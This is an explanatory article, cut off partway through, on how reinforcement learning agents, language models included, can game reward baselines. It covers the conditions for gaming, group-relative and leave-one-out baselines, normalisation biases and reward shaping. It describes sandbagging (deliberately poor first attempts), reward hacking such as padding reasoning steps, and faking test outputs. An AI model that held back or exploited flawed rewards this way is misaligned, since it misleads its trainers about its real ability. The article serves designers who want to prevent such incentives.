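# Gaming of reward baselines in reinforcement learning

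## What is a reward baseline, and what counts as gaming one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. A reward baseline is a second number, or sometimes a state of the world, that designers compare the score against. Often it is the program's own average, so a score of 7 counts for a lot where the program normally gets 4 and for nothing where it normally gets 7. Gaming a baseline means earning more reward by making the comparison easier instead of doing the task better. Many commonly used baselines can't be gamed because they don't meet the conditions that gaming requires.

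### Agents, rewards and returns

The program that acts is the *agent*. At each step it observes the current state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the rule by which it picks, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An *episode* is one complete run: a game of chess, a trip through a maze, one answer to one question. The *return* is the total reward from a given step onward, and this total is what training tries to maximise. Later rewards often count for less than early ones. Designers set a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the return becomes

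$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 add up to 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1.

When the agent is a language model, an episode is typically one answer to a prompt. The reward arrives at the end, either from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that predicts how people would rate it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that designers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 in this setting because they want to improve the answer as a whole, not its individual words. If the return stops at the end of an episode, the agent gains nothing from that episode's effect on the next one.

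The algorithms that popularised reinforcement learning for language models are *policy-gradient* methods. The idea is simple: try some actions, see how each turned out, and make the well-rewarded ones more likely. In symbols, the change to the network's adjustable parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. $\Psi_t$ is a number that measures how well the action turned out. A positive value makes the action more probable and a negative value makes it less probable. The further the value is from zero, the larger the update.

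### Why designers subtract and divide

The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the return itself, but it works badly. Suppose the returns on some task all lie between 90 and 110. Every action the agent tries, including the poor ones, then gets a strong upward push, and the pushes for good and bad actions differ only slightly. Because each update uses a limited number of random trials, noise can easily hide that difference. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from each return gives the *advantage*, and the pushes then range from −10 to +10.

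Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves a mobile network. In one situation it can fly to a busy hotspot, stay where it is, or head for its charging station, with returns of 6.8, 4.0 and 2.7. All three returns are positive, so training on raw returns would reinforce all three actions. The expected return from that situation is 4.2. Subtracting it gives advantages of +2.6, −0.2 and −1.5, so only the flight to the hotspot becomes more likely.

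Many designers then divide by a *normaliser*, usually the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. Tasks pay in different units (game points, seconds saved, share of tests passed), and the size of the reward sets the size of the update. Very large advantages make updates too aggressive; tiny ones make them vanish. *OmniOPSD* (2026), a training method for software that deals with human emotion, has the whole recipe in one line:

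$$A_i = \frac{R_i - b}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for one answer. The baseline $b$ is zero, the mean of the current batch, or a running mean. The divisor $s$ is 1 if all the rewards are equal, and otherwise the standard deviation plus 0.0001.

Advantages measured against a batch's own mean always average zero, so they don't show whether the answers are getting better or worse. Bista warns that normalised advantages can make training look stable while the agent learns the wrong thing, and recommends inspecting the raw rewards separately.

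### Where the numbers come from

The most common baseline is the agent's own average reward, over a batch or over recent history. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm popular for training models to reason, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean to get a *group-relative advantage*. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses an extra network, the value function, to predict the return from each point in an answer. These are all *self-computed baselines*, which come from the agent's own behaviour and rise as it improves.

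A designer can also compare an agent with its own earlier attempt and reward the difference, for example between its first and second drafts. This is called an *improvement reward*.

Or the comparison may be with another program. *ScheduleNet* (2021) is a system that learns to assign jobs to machines, and its developers discuss the choice openly. They score a schedule by its makespan $M$, the time until the last job finishes, relative to the makespan of a baseline policy $\pi_b$:

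$$m = \frac{M(\pi_\theta) - M(\pi_b)}{M(\pi_b)}$$

The same quantity serves as both baseline and normaliser. The developers considered using OR-Tools, an established optimisation package. That would be an *external baseline*, since nothing the learner does changes how well OR-Tools schedules the jobs. They argue, however, that learning becomes unstable if the baseline is too strong, and that the learner gets almost no signal if it is too weak. They instead used the learner's own greedy policy, meaning the same network when it always takes the action it rates highest. Training then doesn't depend on existing schedulers, and they report that this choice also produced better schedules. Self-computed baselines are popular for good reasons, which any case against them has to address.

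The last source of baselines is a hypothetical world. To discourage side effects, designers can penalise an agent for the difference between the actual world and a reference world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers three references. The starting state is the obvious choice, but using it penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. Using the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates others. The paper uses *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is not penalised for idleness or penalised repeatedly for a single action. Although the agent cannot alter the starting state, its earlier actions can alter the situation from which a stepwise comparison begins.

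Normalisers vary in the same way. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a method for making agents explore, divides each raw reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's rewards. Each new batch has a weight of 1 percent in the running averages, so the normalised value of a given reward depends on the agent's recent rewards.

### In the learning rule or in the reward

A school might pay pupils £1 for each mark they gain between an entry test in September and a final exam in June. A pupil who scores 40 and then 80 earns £40. The same pupil could earn £80 by handing in a blank paper in September.

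Now suppose the school pays only for the June mark, and a tutor subtracts the September mark from it to judge which study habits helped. The subtraction is the same as before, but handing in a blank paper in September doesn't earn the pupil anything and only makes the tutor's job harder.

A baseline in the *learning rule* is subtracted from the return when the update is computed. It changes only $\Psi_t$, the weight on each update, so the agent still maximises its plain return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces baselines to reduce the variance of the updates. A baseline provably leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as it does not depend on the action being evaluated. Bista includes a boxed warning: "A baseline is not a penalty and not an extra reward."

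When a baseline is part of the reward, the agent maximises its performance minus the baseline, so it can raise its reward either by performing better or by lowering the baseline.

Which case applies depends on whether the return that credits a behaviour also includes that behaviour's effect on the baseline. Where the formula subtracts the baseline is not a reliable guide. ScheduleNet, for example, subtracts its baseline in the reward, but each reward covers one schedule, and producing a bad schedule does not slow the greedy run it is compared with.

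### Three conditions for gaming

An agent has something to gain from gaming a baseline when all of these hold:

1. Its behaviour moves the baseline, or the normaliser.
2. The baseline enters the return, and the same return covers the behaviour that moved it.
3. At some point, doing the task worse yields more return than doing it better.

The improvement prize meets all of these conditions, and the school can remove any one of them. It can take the entry mark from an exam that the pupil sat before the prize was announced, so that the pupil can't affect the baseline. It can pay for the June mark alone. Or it can pay for September marks at the same rate as for improvement, so that the pupil loses as much by throwing away a mark in September as they later gain from it. The pupil's blank paper is an example of *holding back*, also known as sandbagging, which means performing below ability when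 the result sets a later baseline.

An agent can learn to game a baseline without any plan to do so or any internal notion of a baseline. Suppose an agent makes two attempts in each episode and receives the improvement as its reward. Its policy is partly random, so some first attempts are worse than others by chance. Those episodes tend to show larger improvements and so have higher returns. The update then makes the actions in them more likely, including the poor first attempt. After enough updates, the agent may reliably start badly. This possibility follows from the update rule, but only experiments can settle whether it happens in a real system, because that depends on how often such episodes occur and what else is rewarded.

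### The wider category of reward hacking

Gaming a baseline is one form of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that does not achieve what the designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward that training uses, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward, the one that captures what the designers want. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

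$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true return. The improvement prize fits, even for a school that cares only about what pupils know in June. A pupil who goes from 40 to 80 earns £40. One who scores 0 on purpose and then reaches 60 earns £60 and knows less.

Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. This reverses the true ranking, so the true reward and the robot's reward form a hackable pair. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, although cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

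Skalse and colleagues also leave out intention. By optimisation they mean a search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward. They prove that when all randomised policies are allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every imperfect reward is therefore hackable by this definition, so calling a reward hackable does little to predict what a given training run will do. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

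### Statistical bias and tampering

Two other problems resemble the gaming of a baseline. One is statistical bias, an error in the average update. Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt and they earn 0, 1, 1 and 0.5. The group mean is 0.625, and it includes each answer's own reward, so each answer is compared partly with itself. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a policy-gradient algorithm, instead compares each answer with the mean of the other three, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as keeping the estimate exactly unbiased. The advantages change from −0.625, 0.375, 0.375 and −0.125 to −0.833, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.167. Each is larger by a factor of 4/3 and none changes sign. Using the full group mean therefore made the updates a quarter too small but kept their direction right, and the model could not have exploited this error to earn more.

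The other is reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces the reward signal, for instance by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. The pupil who hands in a blank paper is gaming the baseline, while one who breaks into the office and changes the recorded mark is tampering. Skalse and colleagues consider the line between the two imprecise, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering wherever its effects show in the state of the world. An agent that slows down the reference program it has to beat could be described as doing either, because it leaves the records untouched but still corrupts the measurement.

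## When does a baseline taken from the agent's own results do no harm?

Designers usually compute baselines from the agent's own results, so the agent's behaviour moves most baselines, which meets the first condition for gaming. These baselines usually do no harm because they don't meet the second condition, which is that the action being evaluated can affect the number subtracted from its return. When it can't, the subtraction doesn't change the average update, and training doesn't push the agent to lower the baseline.

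### Why the subtraction cancels out

Write $R(a)$ for the return that follows action $a$, and $J$ for the expected return. The policy-gradient formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

Replacing $R(a)$ with $R(a) - b$ takes away the average of $b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Write $p_a$ for the probability of action $a$. The gradient of $\log p_a$ is the gradient of $p_a$ divided by $p_a$, and averaging over the actions multiplies it by $p_a$ again, so the two factors cancel. If $b$ is the same whichever action the agent draws, the average is therefore

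$$b \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, p_a = b\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \sum_a p_a \Big) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof for language models, where the baseline may depend on the question and the text so far, but not on the next token.

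Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and its only parameter is the probability of going left. Each unit of reward pushes the parameter up by 1/0.8 = 1.25 after a trip to the left and down by 1/0.2 = 5 after a trip to the right. If the reward is the same for every trip, the average push is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 5 = 0. A baseline subtracts the same amount from the reward for every trip, so it doesn't change the average push.

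The proof does not depend on where $b$ came from. $b$ could be last week's average, a guess, or a value network's prediction.

The agent's average return $b$ depends on the policy's parameters, because a better policy has a higher average. If the update differentiated through $b$, it would be maximising the mean return minus itself, which is zero for every policy. The update therefore holds $b$ constant when computing the gradient and uses it only to measure how far each return is from the average. The recipe in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), for example, treats both rewards and baselines as constants in this step.

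### When the baseline depends on the action

If the baseline $\phi(a)$ varies with the action, the proof fails at its first step because $\phi(a)$ can't come out of the sum. The update then follows the gradient of expected $R(a) - \phi(a)$, exactly as if the designers had subtracted the baseline from the reward.

Say action A returns 10 and action B returns 6, with baselines of 8 for A and 2 for B. Return minus baseline is 2 for A and 4 for B, so training moves the agent towards B, the worse action, only because B has the lower baseline.

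There is a known repair. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, give the full update as

$$\left(R(a) - \phi(a)\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\phi(a)\right]$$

On average, the correction in the second term adds back what the baseline subtracted. In the example, the first term favours B by 2 and the second favours A by 6, so A leads by 4, its true margin.

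Researchers had proposed such baselines to make updates less noisy without adding bias. Tucker and colleagues read the published code and found that some of it no longer guaranteed unbiased updates. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the first term by a standard deviation but not the correction, so the two no longer matched. Another program fitted its baseline to a batch of data and then used that baseline on the same batch. A flexible enough network can memorise the batch, and then every difference between result and baseline is zero and the agent learns nothing.

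However, biased updates did not always do worse. The flawed Q-Prop beat both its corrected version and a standard method on two simulated walking and running tasks. The baseline fitted to its own batch did best on one of those tasks and was unstable on the other. None of this was gaming, since the agents had not found a way to benefit by lowering a baseline. But without the correction, they could benefit from an action that lowered it, if one existed.

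### Subtracting the average reward at every step

Designers of agents that run continuously, without episodes, often maximise the average reward per step, $\rho$. They score an action by adding up the rewards that follow it and subtracting $\rho$ for every step. Including the agent's own mean in the sum of rewards looks more dangerous, because a policy that averages 5 per step and one that averages 3 both score zero when each is measured against its own mean.

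But training compares actions under one policy, with the same value of $\rho$ for all of them, so it never compares those two zeros. For example, a courier robot can do a short job, which gives a reward of 10 and lasts 2 steps, or a long job, which gives a reward of 12 and lasts 4. The robot returns to the depot after either job. Short jobs average 5 per step and long jobs average 3.

If the robot always takes long jobs, the mean $\rho$ is 3. A long job then scores 12 − 4 × 3 = 0 and a short one scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so training shifts the robot to short jobs. Once it takes only short jobs, $\rho$ is 5. Short jobs then score 0 and long ones score −8, so the robot keeps taking short jobs. Because the score subtracts the mean for each unit of time a job takes, training leads the robot to the policy with the highest mean.

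In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant $c$ from each reward lowers every policy's long-run average reward by $c$, so it does not change their ranking.

That requires $c$ to be a constant. Real programs use a running estimate of $\rho$, and a bad estimate can make them rank the jobs wrongly for a while. With an estimate of 0.5, the long job would score 10 and the short one 9. The estimate soon recovers, because the robot's actual rewards average at least 3 per step. The agent would gain from a low estimate only if its return also credited early actions for lowering the estimate used for later ones. The usual methods don't do this, because they treat the current estimate as given.

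### Comparing answers within a group

Suppose the GRPO algorithm draws four answers to a prompt, and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Training does not reinforce spoiling some answers to raise the advantages of others. If a group of four answers earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Had one of the two correct answers failed, the other's advantage would have risen from 1 to 1.73, but the failed answer's own advantage would have dropped from 1 to −0.58. Training would then discourage the failed answer, because whether it reinforces an answer depends only on that answer's own advantage. The remaining correct answer's larger advantage would also make correct answers more likely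 next time.

### The sample that counts towards its own average

The group mean isn't quite independent of the answer under evaluation, because that answer's reward makes up one part in $G$ of it, where $G$ is the group size. The model draws the answers separately, so by the proof above the other $G-1$ rewards cancel on average. The answer's own share doesn't:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i)\right] = \nabla_\theta J - \frac{1}{G} \nabla_\theta J = \frac{G-1}{G}\, \nabla_\theta J$$

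The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks by a fraction $1/G$, which is a quarter for groups of four, as already seen, and a sixteenth for groups of sixteen.

Leave-one-out averaging removes the error because it excludes an answer's own reward from that answer's baseline. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applied the method to language models, credits the idea to Kool and colleagues (2019). The method needs no value network. *Back to Basics* found it much more effective than a moving average of past rewards, though it requires generating more answers per prompt.

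Liu, Chen and colleagues think the shrinkage does not matter, because the factor is the same for every update and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. They are right for single answers and a fixed group size.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dr. Kernel* that including an attempt's own return in its baseline matters when a task takes several turns. They trained language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The model had up to three turns to write a kernel and revise it based on how it ran. Each turn earned a reward for correctness and speed, and the return for a turn included the rewards of all later turns. The model made sixteen attempts at each task, but some ended early or ran out of room for text, so later turns had fewer valid attempts to average. With sixteen attempts, the update keeps 94 percent of its proper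 size, but with four it keeps 75 percent and with two only half. Because the shrinkage depends on the number of valid attempts, no single learning rate can correct for it at every turn.

Their second argument is that on hard tasks, a rare success raises the mean it is compared against, which weakens the signal training most needs. That is true, but the signal from the group's failures shrinks by the same proportion, so the balance between success and failure doesn't change. I would give more weight to the first argument, but the two are really the same, because the same factor varies from turn to turn in both.

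Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the leave-one-out version produced, at every turn, a larger share of kernels that were both correct and at least as fast as the reference program. The version with the full group mean stopped improving after about 200 training steps. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model on one set of tasks, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is an open question.

A model doesn't benefit from writing a bad first draft in this set-up either. The baseline for the second turn comes mainly from the other attempts at the same task, and a bad first draft in one attempt doesn't lower the results of the others.

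### Dividing by the standard deviation

Subtracting a proper baseline doesn't change the objective, but dividing by the group's standard deviation does. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out the resulting objective for answers that are simply right or wrong.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Without the division, the expected update follows $\nabla_\theta p$. In a very large group the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so with the division the update becomes

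$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \left( 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p} \right)$$

Training therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts instead of the average of $p$. Each prompt gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$.

Suppose a model can improve on only one of two prompts, raising its success rate either from 1 to 6 percent on a hard prompt or from 50 to 56 percent on a middling one. Improving on the middling prompt raises the plain average more. On the arcsine scale, the gain is 0.29 for the hard prompt and 0.12 for the middling one, so improving on the hard prompt raises the normalised objective more.

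These weights assume very large groups. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite ones, and it yields much milder figures:

| Success probability | Very large group | Group of 16 | Group of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

At $p = 0.01$, about 96 percent of groups of four contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. The rest produce large updates, which nearly offset their rarity. The weight for groups of sixteen is still far below its limit of 10.

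The weight is positive for any group size. The function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ increases from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$, so a model never gains by failing a prompt to make it look hard. Failure may enlarge the next update, but that update pushes towards success. If the network is flexible enough to get every prompt right, the plain and normalised objectives have the same best policy. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to plain $p$, and they think the practical effect of the choice is hard to guess when many prompts compete for the same parameters.

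This reassurance applies to a divisor that the program computes for each group and then discards. A running normaliser that persists across episodes is a separate problem, because the agent's results in one episode change how its rewards are scaled in later ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call the uneven weighting a difficulty bias and remove the division in their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). They point out that designers more commonly normalise over a whole batch of prompts, which gives every prompt in the batch the same divisor.

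Dr. GRPO also drops a second division, by the length of the answer, which comes closer than the first to something a model can exploit. In GRPO, each token (a word or part of a word) in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a weight of −0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The unbiasedness proof doesn't apply because the divisor depends on the answer itself. Making a wrong answer longer doesn't make it count as correct, but it does reduce the penalty on each token.

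Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even as the gains in reward slowed. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and gave substantially shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. The experiment removed both divisions together, so it doesn't show how much harm the difficulty bias does by itself. All five open-source PPO programs they inspected also divided by length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate, or when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates.

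Dividing by the standard deviation does more damage when the outcome depends on chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of random events. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while PPO, leave-one-out and GRPO without the division left them well calibrated.

A small example shows how this can happen. The chance of rain is 70 percent, and two answers predict 60 and 80 percent. Both are scored by squared error against the same day's weather. If it rains, the 80 percent answer wins by 0.12. If it stays dry, it loses by 0.28. Weighted by probability, both margins are 0.084, so on average training doesn't move predictions away from 70 percent. After division by the standard deviation, the winner always gets 1 and the loser −1. The 80 percent answer now wins 70 percent of the time and loses 30 percent of the time by the same margin, so training pushes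 predictions above 70 percent. The arcsine result doesn't rule this out, because it covers only answers that are right or wrong. The divisor has changed which prediction training favours, without any gaming by the model.

### When every answer earns the same

If all four answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the group has no effect on the model. This is harmless if the model has mastered the prompt. It is also common, because a model that succeeds nine times in ten gets all four answers right in about two groups out of three. Four failures also produce no update. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the algorithm can fix this if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer.

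The arithmetic is the same when all four answers earn their reward by the same trick, such as printing the output that a test expects without computing it. When only one answer used the trick and the other three failed, it would have earned an advantage of 1.73, just as an honest solution would. Once all four use it, the group contains nothing better to compare it with, so training leaves the trick in place. If one of the four is then an honest attempt that fails the test while the other three use the trick, the honest attempt gets −1.73.

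A different baseline wouldn't remove the trick. A fixed baseline of 0.5 would give each of the four answers an advantage of 0.5, and if every answer the model might give earns the same reward, the resulting updates cancel on average, as the proof shows. Designers have to give the trick a lower reward than honest work, as Liu, Xu and colleagues did with a check that marks suspect kernels as incorrect.

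## When does an agent gain by lowering the baseline it is measured against?

An improvement reward makes the baseline part of the agent's return, unlike the baselines in the last section, so a poor result now can raise the agent's reward later. Whether the agent gains overall depends on the exact reward rule, and rules that look nearly alike can have opposite effects. Over 100 steps, an agent that alternates between success and failure receives no more reward than a steady performer under one common rule, but fifty times as much under another.

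### Differentiating the return

Write $x_t$ for how well the agent performs at step $t$ and $r_t$ for its reward there. The test is what happens to the return from that step onward if the agent does slightly better and everything else stays the same:

$$\frac{\partial G_t}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial r_t}{\partial x_t} + \gamma \frac{\partial r_{t+1}}{\partial x_t} + \gamma^2 \frac{\partial r_{t+2}}{\partial x_t} + \dots$$

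The first term is the immediate reward for better work. The other terms are the effects of that work on later rewards through the baseline, and they are usually negative. The agent gains by performing well if the sum is positive and by holding back if it is negative.

In the school that pays £1 for each mark of improvement from September to June, an extra mark in September earns nothing at the time and cuts the later prize by £1, so the derivative of total pay with respect to the September mark is −1. If the school also pays £1 for each September mark, the derivative is 0.

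Keeping everything else the same can leave out important effects. Suppose each extra September mark comes from revision that also adds half a mark in June. The true figure for the original prize is then −0.5. A derivative also describes only small changes, so where a payment rule has a threshold or a kink, it is safer to compare the total returns of whole strategies.

### Plain differences

The simplest improvement reward is $r_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$. Over $T$ steps it adds up to

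$$(x_1 - x_0) + (x_2 - x_1) + \dots + (x_T - x_{T-1}) = x_T - x_0$$

When the reward is each result minus the previous one, every result between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the last result minus the first. An agent that starts at 0 and then alternates between 1 and 0 earns 1, −1, 1, −1, and so on. Its total never exceeds 1, which an agent that reaches 1 and stays there earns at the first step. Discounting makes alternation worse. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the alternating agent's return is 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53, compared with 1 for the steady agent.

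The exception is $x_0$, where the derivative is −1 if the agent produces the first result itself and earns nothing for it. This applies to the pupil in September and to a language model that earns a bonus for correcting its first answer.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

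$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With this addition, the best policies are exactly the ones that were best before.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

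$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the bracket:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \left( Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s') \right) \right]$$

This is the first equation again, with $R + F$ as the reward and $Q^* - \Phi$ as the value. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. As with an ordinary baseline, the best action stays the best because the subtracted number doesn't depend on the action. The same identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

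Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change is safe unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

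The theorem applies when a designer adds differences to an existing reward for the task. If $\gamma x_t - x_{t-1}$ were the only reward in an endless task, every policy would earn $-x_0$ and the agent would have nothing to learn. In tasks that end, the potential also has to be zero in the final states, because otherwise a leftover term can change which policy is best. The theorem compares policies from a given starting state, so for it to cover the pupil's September exam, the exam would have to come after the start, with the potential rising from 0 to 40 as the pupil sits it. Shaping would then pay £40 for the paper, which is the same as the repair in which the school pays for September marks too.

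Rewarding differences between scores can even cure a reward problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics problems. The model earned a reward for a correct answer plus the sum of the scores that a second model gave to its reasoning steps. It learned to add empty steps, some only a word or an emoji long, which scored low but above zero. One padded solution reached a return of 146. The model was less accurate after training than one rewarded only for correct answers.

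The summed reward had no limit in this case, and no baseline was involved. Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which replaced each step's score with the difference between adjacent steps' scores. This keeps the total bounded however many steps the model writes. They report that both remedies stabilised training across several models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Paying only for gains

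Charging an agent for every setback can seem harsh, so a designer may decide to ignore losses:

$$r_t = \max(0,\; x_t - x_{t-1})$$

Without the minus signs, the sum no longer collapses. Alternating between 0 and 1 now earns 1 every second step, or 50 over 100 steps, while an agent that reaches 1 and stays there earns 1 only once. At each low point the derivative is $-\gamma$. Doing slightly better there earns nothing immediately, because the result is still below the previous one, and it reduces the next gain by the amount of the improvement.

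A trained agent exploited a rule like this. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. According to the passage Klassen quotes, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Its baseline at each moment was its earlier position, and riding away from the goal moved that baseline back.

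Klassen gives a simplified version with numbers. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions that ends at the goal. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, a forward step gives 2 and a backward step gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting or a time limit, repeating this eventually yields more than 100. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a backward step loses the 3 that a forward step gained. The round trip then totals −2, as it did before the bonus.

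A designer who doesn't want negative rewards could instead reward each result only for the amount by which it beats the agent's best so far. The total reward is then the best result minus the first one, so the agent earns nothing by doing worse in between and then recovering. If the agent produces the first result, it can still gain by making that result worse.

### Ratios

A designer may prefer relative improvement, because a gain of 5 means more to someone who scored 10 than to someone who scored 90. If the reward is $x_t / x_{t-1}$, its derivative with respect to the earlier result is

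$$-\frac{x_t}{x_{t-1}^2}$$

When reward is the ratio of a later score to an earlier one, the marginal gain from lowering the earlier score is inversely proportional to that score's square, so a very low first score can raise the reward enormously. A pupil who scores 40 and then 80 has a ratio of 2, while one who deliberately scores 1 and then 60 has a ratio of 60. If reward were the difference between the scores, the second pupil would still earn more, but only 59 against 40.

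The incentive to lower the first result also grows as that result falls. If the later result is 80, lowering the first from 40 to 39 adds about 0.05 to the ratio, while lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 40. Rewarding the percentage gain instead creates the same incentive, since it is the ratio minus 1. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents division by zero but still leaves the ratio very large when the first result is near zero.

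When the reward is the ratio $x_t / x_{t-1}$, an agent can earn more by alternating between low and high values, even though each drop lowers its reward for that step. Over two steps, an agent that stays at 1 earns 2, while one that moves from 1 to 0.1 and back earns 0.1 on the way down and 10 on the way up, for a total of 10.1. Taking the logarithm of the ratio removes this advantage because the rewards $\log x_t - \log x_{t-1}$ telescope, so their total depends only on the first and last values. An agent can still gain by lowering the first denominator. Speed-up scores for computer code are ratios of this type, and a slower reference program raises them.

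### A running average

The baseline can also be a running average of everything the agent has done so far. After each step the program moves the baseline $b_t$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the newest result:

$$r_t = x_t - b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\, b_t + \alpha\, x_t$$

An extra unit of performance earns 1 immediately. It raises the next baseline by $\alpha$, the one after that by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and so on, which costs the agent

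$$\alpha\gamma + \alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1 - \gamma + \alpha\gamma}$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the extra unit's net worth:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1 - \gamma + \alpha\gamma}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 0.01/0.109, or about 0.09. The agent keeps 9 percent of what good work would otherwise earn. The figure falls as the average adapts faster and as the agent looks further ahead:

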